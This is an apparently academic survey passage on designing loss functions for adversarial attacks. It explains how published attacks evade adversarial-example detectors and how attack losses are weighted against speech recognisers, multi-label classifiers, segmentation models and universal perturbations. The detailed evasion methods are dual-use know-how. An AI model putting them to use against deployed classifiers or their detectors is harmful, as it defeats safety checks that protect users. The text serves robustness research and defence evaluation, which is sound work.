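High confidence doesn't lead to rejection if it survives the noise. An image with a lead of 30 both with and without noise would have D_i = 0. Roth and colleagues tested an attack that might have produced such images. It used expectation over transformation (EOT), the standard way to attack a randomised defence, which relies on the fact that the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

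∇E_r[ L_r(x) ] ≈ (1/n) · Σ_j ∇L_(r_j)(x)

Each r_j is a fresh draw of the defence's randomness. Roth and colleagues averaged the PGD loss over 100 noisy copies of the image at each step. The detector still caught 71.4% of the attacks and flagged 4.5% of clean images.

The averaged loss rewards a higher lead on the noisy copies, which lowers S_i. But it doesn't limit the lead without noise, so C_i keeps growing too. If the attack in the table raised the average lead with noise from 20 to 27 and left the average lead without noise at 30, D_i would fall to 3, still above the threshold.

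### Copying the logits of a real image

A successful attack needs a natural level of confidence, and the logits of a real image provide one. Tramèr and colleagues took a clean image x_t from another class t and used PGD to minimise

‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖²

This objective stops pushing up class t's lead once it matches the lead in the real image, because any further increase raises the distance. If the match is exact, C_i is the same for both images for every class i. The attack always fooled the classifier, and when the detector used one noise distribution, it caught only 17% of the altered images.

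With ten noise distributions, the defence caught even fewer, 10%. Each added distribution is another chance to reject a clean image, so the defence must loosen every threshold to keep its false-positive rate the same.

Matching the logits at x′ alone doesn't control S_i, because images close to x′ may still look like the true class. Tramèr and colleagues therefore applied EOT to the new objective, averaging the distance over noisy copies of x′. If the logits match those of x_t both at x′ and on average around it, S_i and C_i cancel. The attack still always fooled the classifier, and detection fell to 0%, below the rate for clean images. With the PGD loss, averaging over the noise had left detection at 71.4%, so the averaging was sufficient only with the new objective.

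Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (*Are Odds Really Odd?*, 2019) independently found almost the same attack. They matched the average logits of all images that the classifier assigns to class t, using separate averages for clean and noisy images. The table shows how often the statistical test caught each attack on CIFAR-10 at a 5% false-positive rate, over four noise strengths.

| Attack | Share caught |
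|---|---|
| Margin loss | 55.4% to 99.9% |
| Margin loss, averaged over noise | 48.8% to 88.2% |
| Logit matching, averaged over noise | 0% to 2.2% |

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the benefit of matching because the margin attacks used κ = 50. They kept increasing the margin until the target class led by 50 logits, which encourages the overconfidence that the test detects. Attacks with a lower κ might have evaded the test more often.

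Hosseini and colleagues also trained a small neural network to recognise adversarial images from their clean and noisy logits. It caught at most 1.6% of the logit-matching attacks. After training on such attacks, it caught 62.7%, so the copied logits were still distinguishable from real ones. An attack that targeted the retrained detector reduced this to 1.7%. After many rounds of attack and retraining, the detector caught 2.9%.

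Like the squared distance to a class centre, the distance to the target logits is a reliable objective only if the attack can bring it near zero. This is easy with an ordinary classifier, but Tramèr and colleagues note that it is hard with an adversarially trained one. They expect logit matching to fail if the same detector is combined with a robust classifier, and they leave open how well that combination would resist attacks.

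### Four terms and one weight

*A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2019) tries to block both ways of evading detection with separate checks. The first adds random noise and rejects the image if the class probabilities change too much. The second runs a gradient attack on the image and rejects it if changing the classifier's answer takes too many steps. Natural images tend to pass both checks because they withstand random noise but lie close to a boundary in a few directions. An adversarial image pushed deep into the wrong class to withstand noise should fail the second check.

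To test the defence, Yu and colleagues built an attack that minimises

L = λL₁ + L₂ + L₃ + L₄

- L₁ is the cross-entropy between the classifier's output and a target set of probabilities. The target is the clean image's own probabilities with those of the true class and class t swapped, which avoids an extreme confidence in t.
- L₂ is the average change in the probabilities under noise.
- L₃ is low if a single gradient step towards a random other class nearly reaches that class.
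- L₄ is low if a single gradient step away from class t makes the classifier abandon it.

The weight λ was 2 on ImageNet and 3 on CIFAR-10, to make sure the attack fooled the classifier. The other three terms had no weights. L₂ falls as the image moves away from the boundary, while L₃ and L₄ fall as it moves closer, so progress on one check can undo progress on the other.

The published results show this trade-off. On ImageNet, Yu and colleagues varied only the learning rate, which sets the step size. In the table, each individual check and the combined detector have a false-positive rate of 20%, so the combined detector's figure can be lower than a single check's.

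| Learning rate | Caught by the noise check | Caught by the boundary check (targeted form) | Caught by the combined detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 58.5% | 20.5% | 49.4% |
| 0.03 | 13.2% | 64.9% | 49.0% |
| 0.1 | 6.6% | 72.4% | 61.2% |

Larger steps let the attack pass the noise check, but the images then failed the boundary check. Yu and colleagues concluded that the two criteria are "mutually exclusive" and claimed a worst-case detection rate of 49%. But natural images satisfy both criteria, so they can't be mutually exclusive in general. The table shows only that optimizing this sum of terms seldom produced images that satisfy both.

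A one-dimensional example shows how minimising a weighted sum of two loss terms can miss the images that pass both of a detector's checks. Let r be the image's depth past the boundary, and suppose the noise check requires r to be at least 1 and the boundary check requires it to be at most 1.5. If one term falls linearly with r and the other rises linearly, their weighted sum has a constant slope. Minimising it takes r either to 0 or as far as the budget allows, and no choice of weights makes r settle between 1 and 1.5. Terms that stay at zero once their check passes, such as [1 − r]⁺ and [r − 1.5]⁺, avoid this problem because their sum is zero exactly where both checks pass.

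The real boundary check counts steps and has no useful gradient, so Tramèr and colleagues gave up on a combined loss. They first ran 100 steps of PGD to get an adversarial image x′ with high confidence. They then searched the straight line between it and the clean image x:

x_α = αx′ + (1 − α)x

At α = 1 the image is too deep in the wrong class to pass the boundary check, and at α = 0 it is the clean image. A value in between often gives an image that the classifier gets wrong and both checks accept. Trying 1,000 values of α took several minutes per image because the defence runs its own gradient attack for each one. The grid also sometimes missed the right value.

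A binary search was faster. It starts at α = 0.5. If the image passes the noise check but is too far from the boundary, the search moves towards the clean image. If it is close enough to the boundary but fails the noise check, the search moves towards x′. If it fails both, the attack generates a new x′ and starts again. (The paper's printed updates change α in the opposite direction, which contradicts its own definition of α.)

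This attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, with 0% detection on both. It needs only a yes-or-no result from each check, so it has no loss terms to balance.

Part of its success may come from a flaw in the defence. The boundary check used the PGD code described earlier, which left out the sign function, so the number of steps is a poor measure of distance. Tramèr and colleagues think the defence would probably have worked better if it had used standard PGD, though they didn't test this.

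### Stopping as soon as the detector accepts

Another of the thirteen defences, Li and colleagues' 2019 generative classifier, computes each class's logit from four terms. It generates random internal codes for the image, tries to reconstruct the image and the label from them, and scores the results. A detector then rejects the image if its class probabilities differ too much from the average for the predicted class.

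Tramèr and colleagues compared the four terms and found that only one, the cross-entropy of the reconstructed label, varied much between classes. PGD on that term alone cut accuracy to below 5% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The detector caught 20% of these attacks on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10, even though the loss didn't include the detector. Adding the detector's own measure to the attack was slow and didn't work.

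On CIFAR-10, the defence first extracts features by passing the image through part of an ordinary network. Perturbing an image so that its features match those of an image from another class fooled both the classifier and the detector every time. As with logits, whatever the defence computes from the matched features has the same value as it would for a real image.

On MNIST, each adversarial image worked about 90% of the time, because the classifier's random codes changed its answer from one run to the next. The classifier also misclassified unaltered images up to 10% of the time. To test whether this randomness explained the remaining failures, Tramèr and colleagues fixed the random numbers, which did not affect the classifier's accuracy. They then ran PGD on the single term and stopped at the first step where the image also fooled the detector. This attack succeeded on every image.

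The stopping rule presumably works because the wrong class's probability rises gradually. As it goes from too low to too high, it passes through values that are normal for that class, and the detector accepts the image at those values.

### A prefix that has to agree with the whole

Adding the two loss terms together does no harm if the same change can satisfy both. A 2019 speech-recognition defence by Yang and colleagues illustrates this. An adversarial recording makes the system transcribe a phrase the attacker chose. The detector transcribes the beginning of the recording separately and compares the result with the beginning of the full transcript. On a normal recording, the two nearly agree. A standard attack often depends on the complete recording, so cutting the recording short tends to spoil the hidden phrase.

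The attack therefore succeeds only if the model transcribes the full recording as the target phrase and the shortened one as matching text. The shortened recording has two possible targets, which affect the attack differently. Suppose the recording says "the cat sat down" and the target phrase is "open the front door". Early in the attack, the full transcript still begins with "the cat".

If the attack pushes the shortened recording towards the current transcript, one loss term favours "the cat" at the start while the other favours "open the", and they conflict until the full transcript has changed. If the attack instead pushes the shortened recording towards the beginning of the target phrase, both terms favour "open the" in the opening seconds from the first step.

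Tramèr and colleagues used the second version and minimised

L(f(x′), t) + L(f(x′_pre), t_pre)

where x′_pre is the shortened recording and t_pre is the start of the target phrase, cut to the length of the current transcript of x′_pre. They had expected to need a separate weight for each term, but equal weights were enough. The strongest version of the defence picks the cut-off point at random, between 20% and 80% of the recording. The attack handled this by optimising for cuts at 25%, 50% and 75% together, and the results also held for cuts in between.

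The attack produced the target phrase and evaded the detector on every recording. Adding the detector raised the attack's median ℓ∞ distortion by about 12%, from 41 to 46 on a scale of 65,536 sound levels.

Yang and colleagues had described nearly the same attack, but theirs sometimes failed even with no limit on distortion. An attack that can change the recording without limit should always succeed, so Tramèr and colleagues suspected a mistake in the implementation. They couldn't confirm this because the code wasn't public.

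### One gradient at a time

Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, looked for a rule that would work against many detectors. Let L be a loss that falls as the classifier moves towards the target class t, and let g be a detector score that is positive when the detector flags the image. The usual attack minimises L + λg, which can waste perturbation on the classifier when it is already fooled and the detector is not, or the reverse. They point out that the right λ may also change during a run, so that no fixed value works throughout.

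Their first rule, selective gradient descent, has no λ. Write a = ∇L and b = ∇g. Each step moves the image

- against a, if the classifier does not yet output t
- against b, if it does.

This is the two-part loss from the attack on the integrated classifier with κ = 0. Selective steps never target the classifier when it already outputs t, but a step on one objective can undo the previous step on the other. For example, with a = (2, 0) and b = (−1, 1), a step of length 1 in the direction −a lowers L by 2 but raises g by 1.

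The second rule, orthogonal gradient descent, removes the part of each gradient that affects the other objective:

a⊥ = a − (a·b / ‖b‖²) · b, if the classifier does not yet output t

b⊥ = b − (a·b / ‖a‖²) · a, if it does

In the example a·b = −2 and ‖b‖² = 2, so a⊥ = (2, 0) + (−1, 1) = (1, 1). A step of length 1 against a⊥ lowers L by 1.41 and leaves g unchanged. The attack makes less progress on the classifier per unit of distance but doesn't undo its progress on the detector.

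Implementations should use the formulas above, because the one printed in the 2021 paper doesn't give a step orthogonal to b under the usual notation. It subtracts the projection of b onto a, which leaves a multiple of a. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024), a later paper on training detectors against attacks, prints the same form. Its untargeted version attacks the classifier while the classifier's answer is still right and the detector while the image is flagged. Both conditions can hold at once, and the formula then doesn't specify which step to take.

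Bryniarski and colleagues tested four published detectors:

- Honeypot plants deliberate weak spots in the classifier during training and flags images that produce the same internal activity as those spots.
- Dense Layer Analysis (DLA) trains a second network to recognise adversarial images from the classifier's internal activity.
- The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector (SID) compares the classifier with a copy that sees a transformed version of the image.
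- The steganalysis detector looks for unusual differences between neighbouring pixels, as programs that search for hidden messages do.

They ran the first three on CIFAR-10 and the last on ImageNet, and chose all the target classes at random. The table gives the share of attacks that reached the target class and evaded the detector at ε = 0.01. The 5% and 50% are the shares of clean images that the detector flags.

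| Detector | Success in the original evaluation | Selective, 5% | Orthogonal, 5% | Selective, 50% | Orthogonal, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 99.8% | 100% | 50.5% | 93% |
| DLA | at most 13% | 83% | 37.4% | 44.1% | 16.3% |
| SID | at most 9% | 91.1% | 93.1% | 49.1% | 76.6% |
| Steganalysis | 3% | not run | 98.8% | not run | 54% |

At ε = 0.031, close to the standard 8/255, every attack they ran succeeded at least 99.6% of the time with 5% of clean images flagged. No defender would accept a detector that rejects half of all clean images, but that setting separates the two rules more clearly. (The paper's text gives over 99.9% for Honeypot at that setting, but its table has at most 93%.)

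The results leave little doubt that the first three detectors fail. The steganalysis result is less direct, because Bryniarski and colleagues replaced the detector's original final stage, which has no useful gradient, with a small neural network. The results also don't show how much the new rules improve on a weighted sum. The paper compares them with the defenders' own attacks, which may have been weak for other reasons, and its tables include no run of L + λg with a well-chosen λ.

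### When orthogonal steps fail

Orthogonal steps were stronger than selective steps on Honeypot and SID, but on DLA they succeeded less than half as often. Bryniarski and colleagues don't explain the difference, but it may arise because orthogonal steps make little progress when a and b point in nearly opposite directions. If θ is the angle between a and b, the length of a⊥ is ‖a‖ · sin θ, so an orthogonal step of fixed length makes only sin θ times as much progress on L as a step directly against a. That fraction is 71% at 135°, the angle in the example, and 17% at 170°.

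When the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, a⊥ is zero. Any small step that helps one objective then hurts the other, so selective steps go back and forth and orthogonal steps have zero length. A different starting point or target class may avoid the conflict.

The orthogonal step is also zero when the gradients point the same way, but here the rule causes the failure. With a = (2, 0) and b = (1, 0), a step against a would lower both L and g, but the projection removes all of it. Even when the gradients only partly agree, the rule discards progress on the detector that would not have set back the attack on the classifier. An attack can avoid this by projecting only when a·b is negative. If the gradients of DLA's detector and classifier often agree, that would explain why selective steps did better, but the paper reports no angles between them.

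Rescaling also causes trouble when a⊥ is close to zero, because PGD usually gives every step the same length and so turns a tiny a⊥ into a full step whose direction may be mostly rounding error. Under the ℓ∞ norm, taking the sign can also destroy the orthogonality. For example, a⊥ = (3, 1) is orthogonal to b = (1, −3), but the signed step (−1, −1) raises g by 2. Even an exactly orthogonal step leaves g unchanged only over short distances, because b changes as the image changes.

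Bryniarski and colleagues advise against applying the method to a new defence without understanding it. Since neither rule was better on every detector, a tester can run both on each image.

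## One budget for many outputs: speech, labels, pixels and whole datasets

An attacker must meet two conditions with one perturbation when a detector guards a classifier, and thousands when attacking some other models. A speech recogniser may output a symbol for every fiftieth of a second of sound, a multi-label classifier decides whether a photograph shows each of many objects, and a segmentation model assigns a class to every pixel. The usual attack loss for such a model sums the losses for all outputs. The outputs share one perturbation budget, so a change that helps with one may leave less of the budget for the others.

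Some of these attacks succeed only if every output is what the attacker wants, for example when a recording must be transcribed as an exact sentence. In others, success is a count, such as the number of wrong pixels, and the loss should rise with that count. A sum of losses over the outputs can fail to rise with it, even if each term is a consistent loss for its own output, as happens with the margin averaged over images.

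### Three pixels and two possible steps

Suppose a segmentation model has two classes, so it misclassifies a pixel when it assigns the true class a probability below 0.5. An image has three pixels, and the first is already misclassified. The attack has enough budget left for one of two steps. The table gives the probability of the true class at each pixel.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Total cross-entropy | Wrong pixels |
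|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 4.10 | 1 |
| After step A | 0.005 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 6.41 | 1 |
| After step B | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 4.59 | 3 |

Step A raises the total cross-entropy by 2.30 and flips no pixels, while step B raises it by 0.49 and flips two. An attack that maximises this total therefore takes step A.

The problem comes from summing losses that have no upper limit. Cross-entropy's ambiguous band is not the cause, because there are only two classes. Summing the log-probability margins also leads to choosing step A, which raises that sum by 2.35, while step B raises it by 1.01.

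The gradient has the same bias. For a pixel whose true class has probability p, the derivative of cross-entropy with respect to the true logit has size 1 − p, which is 0.95 for pixel 1, 0.45 for pixel 2 and 0.40 for pixel 3. Pixel 1 is already misclassified, yet its derivative is larger than the other two combined.

### Speech: characters that are already right

Carlini and Wagner (2018) ran into this problem in *Audio Adversarial Examples* when they attacked DeepSpeech, a speech-to-text network. Their attack adds a quiet perturbation δ to a recording so that the network transcribes it as a phrase they chose. It succeeds only if the transcript matches the phrase exactly.

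DeepSpeech splits the recording into 50 frames per second and gives each frame a probability for every letter, the space and a blank symbol. To get text from a sequence of symbols, it merges consecutive repeats and then deletes the blanks, so "a, a, b, blank, blank, b" becomes "abb". Many sequences, called alignments, can give the same phrase. The standard training loss, connectionist temporal classification (CTC), is minus the logarithm of the total probability of the alignments that give the phrase.

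The first version of the attack minimises ‖δ‖₂² + c · CTC, with a cap on the loudness of δ. Whenever it finds a solution, it lowers the cap and continues. Carlini and Wagner attacked 100 recordings with ten random target phrases each and reached every target. On average, the perturbation's peak was 31 decibels below the recording's peak, or about 2.8% of its amplitude.

CTC loss reaches zero only when the target phrase has a probability of 1, so minimizing it keeps changing the perturbation after the transcript is correct. It also keeps acting on characters that are already correct. If the target is "ABCD" and the network transcribes "ABCX", the only useful change is to turn the X into a D, but the loss also falls when the A becomes more like an A.

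Carlini and Wagner therefore fixed an alignment, with one target symbol π_i for each frame i, and gave each frame its own clipped margin:

ℓ_i = max( max_(s≠π_i) f_i(s) − f_i(π_i), 0 )

Here f_i(s) is the network's score for symbol s in frame i. Once the target symbol leads, ℓ_i is zero and the frame stops affecting the attack. (The printed formula subtracts the other way round, which contradicts the paper's own explanation.)

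They also replaced the single constant c with one constant per frame, c_i, and minimised ‖δ‖₂² + Σ_i c_i · ℓ_i. Some characters are harder to produce than others, and a shared constant has to be large enough for the hardest one, which makes it larger than necessary for the rest.

Trying every alignment would take too long, so the attack has two stages:

1. Run the CTC attack until it succeeds, and record the most likely symbol in each frame.
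2. Keep that alignment fixed, start from the perturbation already found, and minimise the new objective.

The mean distortion fell from −31 to −38 decibels, which makes the perturbation's peak less than half as high. We can't attribute the whole drop to the clip, because the second stage also adds the separate constants and further optimisation from a finished solution, and Carlini and Wagner report no test of each change alone.

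The new recordings also meet an easier condition, since they work reliably only against a greedy decoder, which takes the most likely symbol in each frame. A beam-search decoder, which weighs several alignments at once, often transcribed them as text close but not identical to the target.

Even for a greedy decoder, the new loss is stricter than necessary. Over three frames, "a, a, b" and "a, b, b" both give "ab", but if the attack has fixed the first alignment, the second has a positive loss. Carlini and Wagner relaxed the loss when they wanted the network to transcribe audio as silence. Each frame can then be either a blank or a space, so they compared the higher of those two scores with the highest score among the other symbols.

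*Weighted-Sampling Audio Adversarial Example Attack* (2019) reports that most of these recordings lose the target transcript when random noise too faint to hear is added. Clipping the loss at zero may be part of the reason. As with a single output, a positive κ should make the result more robust but the perturbation louder.

### Labels that stop just short

Clipping stops an attack from wasting perturbation on outputs that have already flipped, but the attack can still waste it on outputs that never flip. *Champagne Taste on a Beer Budget* (van Thiel) studied this problem in multi-label classifiers, which give every label a confidence between 0 and 1 and report the labels that score above a threshold. The goal was to flip as many labels as possible, in either direction, within an ℓ∞ budget.

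The baseline attack was a version of PGD with momentum. It set each label's target to the opposite of the model's current answer and minimised binary cross-entropy summed over all the labels. On one photograph with 80 possible labels, at ε = 0.02, this raised the confidence of most labels substantially. But 14 of them ended between 0.4 and 0.5, just short of flipping, so the perturbation used to raise them was wasted.

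This loss has the opposite bias to the one in the three-pixel example, because it puts the most weight on the labels furthest from flipping. When an attack minimises cross-entropy towards the opposite answer, the size of the gradient at each label's logit equals the distance between the model's probability and that answer. If the opposite answer is 1, a label at 0.05 gets a gradient of size 0.95, and a label at 0.45 gets one of only 0.55.

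With a small budget, an attack should give up on some labels. Suppose three absent labels each need a rise of 1.2 in their logits to flip, and the budget allows a total rise of 3. If the attack raises each logit by 1, all three labels end at a confidence of 0.45 and none flips. If it concentrates on two, both flip. With real labels, the budget can't be divided so neatly, because one change to the image moves many logits together.

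van Thiel proposed two remedies. One, CLASS, leaves most of the difficult choices to a selection step: it estimates how easily each label flips and how labels move together, then applies binary cross-entropy to a chosen subset. The other, SLAM, keeps every label in the loss but changes the shape of the loss curve according to how many flips the budget is likely to allow.

A label's confidence before the attack takes little compute to measure and helps predict how easily the label flips. For absent labels, van Thiel found a correlation of 0.72 to 0.76 between the two in three of four combinations of model and dataset, and none in the fourth.

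In the best cases from tests on two models and three datasets, CLASS flipped 131% more labels than the baseline and SLAM flipped 61% more. CLASS uses rules specific to each classifier to decide how many labels to target. The study is in Delft University of Technology's repository under one author's name, with no journal or conference in its heading, so it is probably a student thesis and its figures may not have been peer reviewed.

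*Multi-label Adversarial Attack with New Measures and Self-paced Constraint Weighting* (Su, Wu and Zhu, accepted by *IEEE Transactions on Image Processing* in 2024) supports the same idea. It describes an attack meant to hide a person, a motorbike and a boat by pushing the confidence for each below 0.5. With equal weights, the confidences were 0.62, 0.55 and 0.38, so the attack hid only the boat. When the weight on "person" was cut to a tenth, they were 0.87, 0.39 and 0.37, so the attack hid both the motorbike and the boat.

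For each of 400 images, Su and colleagues then multiplied the weights on the five hardest requirements by a factor between 0 and 2. On average, the attack failed more badly as the factor rose. Their method adjusts the weights during the run, according to how hard each requirement is to meet.

The two kinds of attack should therefore treat difficult outputs in opposite ways. In speech, one wrong character spoils the phrase, so the attack has to give the hardest character as much weight as it needs. When every flip counts separately, the attack should give hard labels less weight, because one of them can use up perturbation that would have flipped two others.

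### Reweighting the pixels

Segmentation models have far more outputs, often over 100,000 pixels per image. Researchers usually report the share of pixels the model classifies correctly and the mean intersection over union, or mIoU. For one class, intersection over union is the number of pixels the model correctly assigns to the class, divided by the number that belong to the class or that the model assigns to it. The mIoU is the average over all classes. Lower values of both measures mean a stronger attack.

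Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SegPGD*, split total cross-entropy into a sum over the pixels that are still correct and a sum over those that are already wrong. Their attack maximises

L = (1 − λ) · Σ_correct L_j + λ · Σ_wrong L_k, with λ = (t − 1)/(2T)

at step t of T. In a run of 100 steps, λ is 0 at the first step, 0.25 at step 51 and 0.495 at the last. The attack starts by ignoring the wrong pixels and ends by treating all the pixels almost equally. Gu and colleagues tried two other schedules with the same endpoints, and they worked about as well.

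On PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs with 20 object classes and a background class, 100 steps of PGD reduced the mIoU of one adversarially trained network to 13.89%, while 100 steps of SegPGD reduced it to 9.67%. For a network trained against a longer attack, the figures were 16.97% and 16.20%. SegPGD differs from PGD only in the loss weights, so this comparison measures their effect more directly than most. The effect varies a good deal between models.

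Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, tried two other ways to reduce the influence of misclassified pixels. They first proved that cross-entropy has this problem in general. For K classes, the squared length of its gradient with respect to a pixel's logits lies between (1 − p)² · K/(K − 1) and (1 − p)² + (1 − p), where p is the probability of the true class. Both bounds rise as p falls, so the most confidently misclassified pixels tend to have the most influence.

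Their first alternative is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far the predicted probabilities are from a distribution that gives the true class a probability of 1. It never exceeds log 2. Its pull on the true logit has size

½ · p(1 − p) · log((1 + p)/p)

which goes to zero when a pixel is confidently wrong. It also goes to zero when a pixel is confidently right, and is largest for a pixel near or just past the decision boundary.

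Their second alternative, masked cross-entropy, multiplies each pixel's cross-entropy by 1 if the pixel is still correct and by 0 if it is wrong. The next table compares the pulls on the three pixels in the earlier example before either step, with the pull on pixel 2 set to 1 for each loss.

| Loss | Pixel 1 (already wrong) | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 2.11 | 1 | 0.89 |
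| SegPGD, halfway through | 0.70 | 1 | 0.89 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.56 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 0 | 1 | 0.89 |

The Jensen-Shannon loss ranks the two steps correctly. It totals 0.95 at the start, 1.03 after step A and 1.08 after step B. But if step A had instead moved pixel 1 from 0.10 to 0.01, it would have raised the loss by 0.140, compared with 0.135 for step B, and step A would have ranked first. A bounded loss therefore reduces the budget wasted on wrong pixels but doesn't eliminate the waste.

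### Accuracy under each loss

Croce and colleagues compared the losses on several models. The table gives their results for a robust PASCAL VOC model. Without an attack, this model labels 92.7% of pixels correctly and has an mIoU of 75.9%. CosPGD, which Agnihotri and Keuper introduced in 2023, weights each pixel's cross-entropy by how closely the model's scores for that pixel match the true label. Every attack except the last ran for 300 steps.

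| Attack | Accuracy at 4/255 | Accuracy at 8/255 | Accuracy at 12/255 | mIoU at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosPGD | 89.0% | 77.8% | 56.6% | 47.3% |
| SegPGD | 88.7% | 74.2% | 45.3% | 41.4% |
| Jensen-Shannon | 88.7% | 73.9% | 38.6% | 41.3% |
| Masked cross-entropy | 89.2% | 74.0% | 31.5% | 40.6% |
| Balanced masked cross-entropy | 90.4% | 77.4% | 36.9% | 38.4% |
| SEA (all three new losses) | 88.6% | 71.7% | 28.1% | 34.6% |

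At the smallest budget the attacks hardly differ. At 12/255, accuracy is 25 points lower under masked cross-entropy than under CosPGD.

The losses are only part of the reason Croce and colleagues' attack did better than SegPGD and CosPGD. They ran their own losses with APGD and a shrinking budget: 90 steps at twice the allowed ε, 90 at 1.5ε and 120 at ε. For a fixed number of steps, this schedule lowered accuracy for almost every loss they tried, especially at ε = 12/255. They ran SegPGD and CosPGD with ordinary PGD, using their own implementations because the original code wasn't available.

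For those two attacks, they also kept the image with the highest loss from each run. As the three-pixel example shows, that image need not have the most wrong pixels. The comparison among their own three losses is fairer because they all used the same optimiser and schedule.

The balanced loss in the table aims at mIoU. A class with few pixels counts as much in the mIoU as a class with many, so the attack should give its pixels more weight. The mIoU also pools pixels from the whole test set, so an attack can't optimise it one image at a time. Croce and colleagues used an upper limit instead. If TP is the number of correct pixels in a class, FP the number that the model wrongly assigns to it, and FN the number it misses, then

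TP/(TP + FP + FN) ≤ TP/(TP + FN)

The right-hand side is the accuracy within the class. Lowering its average over the classes forces the mIoU down. An attack can do this on each image separately by dividing each pixel's loss by the number of pixels in its class. If one class has 100 pixels and another has 10,000, a pixel in the smaller class gets 100 times the weight of a pixel in the larger one.

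The balanced loss gave the lowest mIoU of the five single attacks in 15 of 18 tests, but it usually left more pixels correctly classified than the unbalanced loss. Which loss is better depends on whether success is measured by mIoU or by the number of misclassified pixels.

SEA runs an attack with each of the three new losses and keeps the most damaging result. For accuracy, it can choose separately for each image. The best choice for mIoU depends on the other images, so SEA starts with the results of the best single attack and changes which attack's result it uses for one image at a time while the mIoU keeps falling.

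### Pixels that turn correct again

The drawback of masking is that once the attack ignores a wrong pixel, the next step can make it correct again. Suppose pixel 2 has a margin of +0.1, so it is just wrong, and pixel 3 has a margin of −0.2. A step that raises pixel 3's margin by 0.3 flips it, but may also lower pixel 2's margin by 0.2. Pixel 2 is then correct again, and the number of wrong pixels hasn't changed. At the next step, the mask removes pixel 3 from the loss and restores pixel 2, so the attack may undo the step it just took.

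Gu and colleagues gave this as their reason for varying the weights during the attack. Masking, which is the same as keeping λ at 0 throughout, didn't work well in their tests. Small fixed values of λ were not reliably better, because they could also let misclassified pixels become correct again late in the run.

Yet masked cross-entropy gave the lowest accuracy of the five single attacks in 11 of the 18 tests that Croce and colleagues ran. They conjecture that the size of the budget decides which loss is better. With a large budget, most wrong pixels are far past the decision boundary and seldom become correct again, so the attack can ignore them, but with a small budget many are only just wrong and still need some weight. Their results are consistent with this, since on the model in the table the Jensen-Shannon loss was half a point stronger at 4/255 and masking was 7 points stronger at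 12/255. Their better optimiser may also help explain why masking did well for them and badly for Gu and colleagues.

The mask also makes the loss value misleading. In the three-pixel example, masked cross-entropy falls from 1.11 at the start to 0 after step B, even though every pixel is then wrong. As with the two-part loss for the per-class detectors, this matters for APGD, which compares loss values, but not for PGD. Croce and colleagues therefore applied the mask only when computing the gradient. APGD then compares values of ordinary cross-entropy, which still ranks step A above step B.

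A buffer would make masking less risky. In 2017, Metzen and colleagues built a targeted attack on segmentation that ignored a pixel only after the model assigned it to the target class with confidence above a set threshold. Like κ for a single output, the threshold allows that confidence to fall somewhat before the model classifies the pixel correctly.

Croce and colleagues also tried their losses in adversarial training and found no improvement over cross-entropy. This fits Robey and colleagues' argument that attackers and defenders need different losses. A defender most needs to correct the confidently wrong pixels that an attacker can ignore.

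### Segmentation attacks in 2025 and 2026

No fixed weighting has clearly proved best since then. *TsallisPGD* (2026) compares six attacks, each run for 300 steps, on PASCAL VOC and two larger scene datasets. Its own attack changes the weighting during the run through a single parameter, q, using the same schedule for every model and budget. This attack had the best average rank for both accuracy and mIoU. Among the five older attacks, masked cross-entropy had the best average rank for accuracy (2.43) and CosPGD had the best for mIoU (2.57).

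CosPGD's strong result is surprising because it was one of the weakest attacks in the earlier comparison. The difference may come from the code or the optimiser, which again suggests that the 2023 results overstate the effect of the loss. The older attacks in the 2026 comparison also don't include the balanced masked loss, which directly targets mIoU.

*Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (2026) criticises the division of pixels into correct and wrong. Attacking correct pixels with a confidence of 1 had little effect, while pixels near the edges of objects were easier to change. The confident pixels are like the labels that were hard to change in the Delft study. The paper also points out that segmentation models use neighbouring pixels to correct a local mistake, so how hard a pixel is to flip depends on the pixels around it. None of the weights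 above accounts for this.

Some models don't provide a loss for each pixel. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) found that one of them, Mask2Former, looked slightly more robust than other models under 20 steps of PGD. The paper describes it as "merely harder to attack", since attacks such as SegPGD need each pixel's contribution to the loss.

### One perturbation for a whole dataset

A universal perturbation is a single change δ that an attacker can add to almost any image to fool a classifier. The outputs that share the budget are now the answers for different images. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, looked for such a δ by maximising the average cross-entropy over a set of training images. In principle, a perturbation can make that average as large as it likes by fooling one image with extreme confidence. They therefore capped each image's loss at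 a constant β:

maximise (1/N) · Σ_i min( L_CE(x_i + δ, y_i), β ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Suppose there are 100 images and a thousand classes, and every image starts with a cross-entropy of 0.5. One perturbation raises a single image to 200, for an average of 2.50. Another raises twenty images to 9, for an average of 2.20, and fools all twenty. Without a cap, the first perturbation has the higher average loss. Capping each image's loss at β = 9 lowers the first average to 0.59 and leaves the second at 2.20, so the second perturbation scores higher.

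With a thousand classes, a correctly classified image has a loss of at most 6.91, so a cap of 9 affects only images that are certainly misclassified. The gap between the two values also provides a buffer, because an image whose loss later falls below 9 influences the attack again before it can be classified correctly.

Even with the cap, the average loss doesn't exactly track the number of errors. A perturbation that raised the loss on all 100 images to 2.3 might fool none of them, because with a thousand classes the true class can still be the most likely at a probability of 0.1. Its average would still be higher than the 2.20 of the perturbation that fools twenty.

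Shafahi and colleagues tested the cap by itself on Inception-V3, an ImageNet classifier. They kept the optimiser the same, repeated each run with five random sets of training images, and found the attack was stronger with β = 9 than with no cap. This is better evidence for clipping than the speech results, where several things changed at once.

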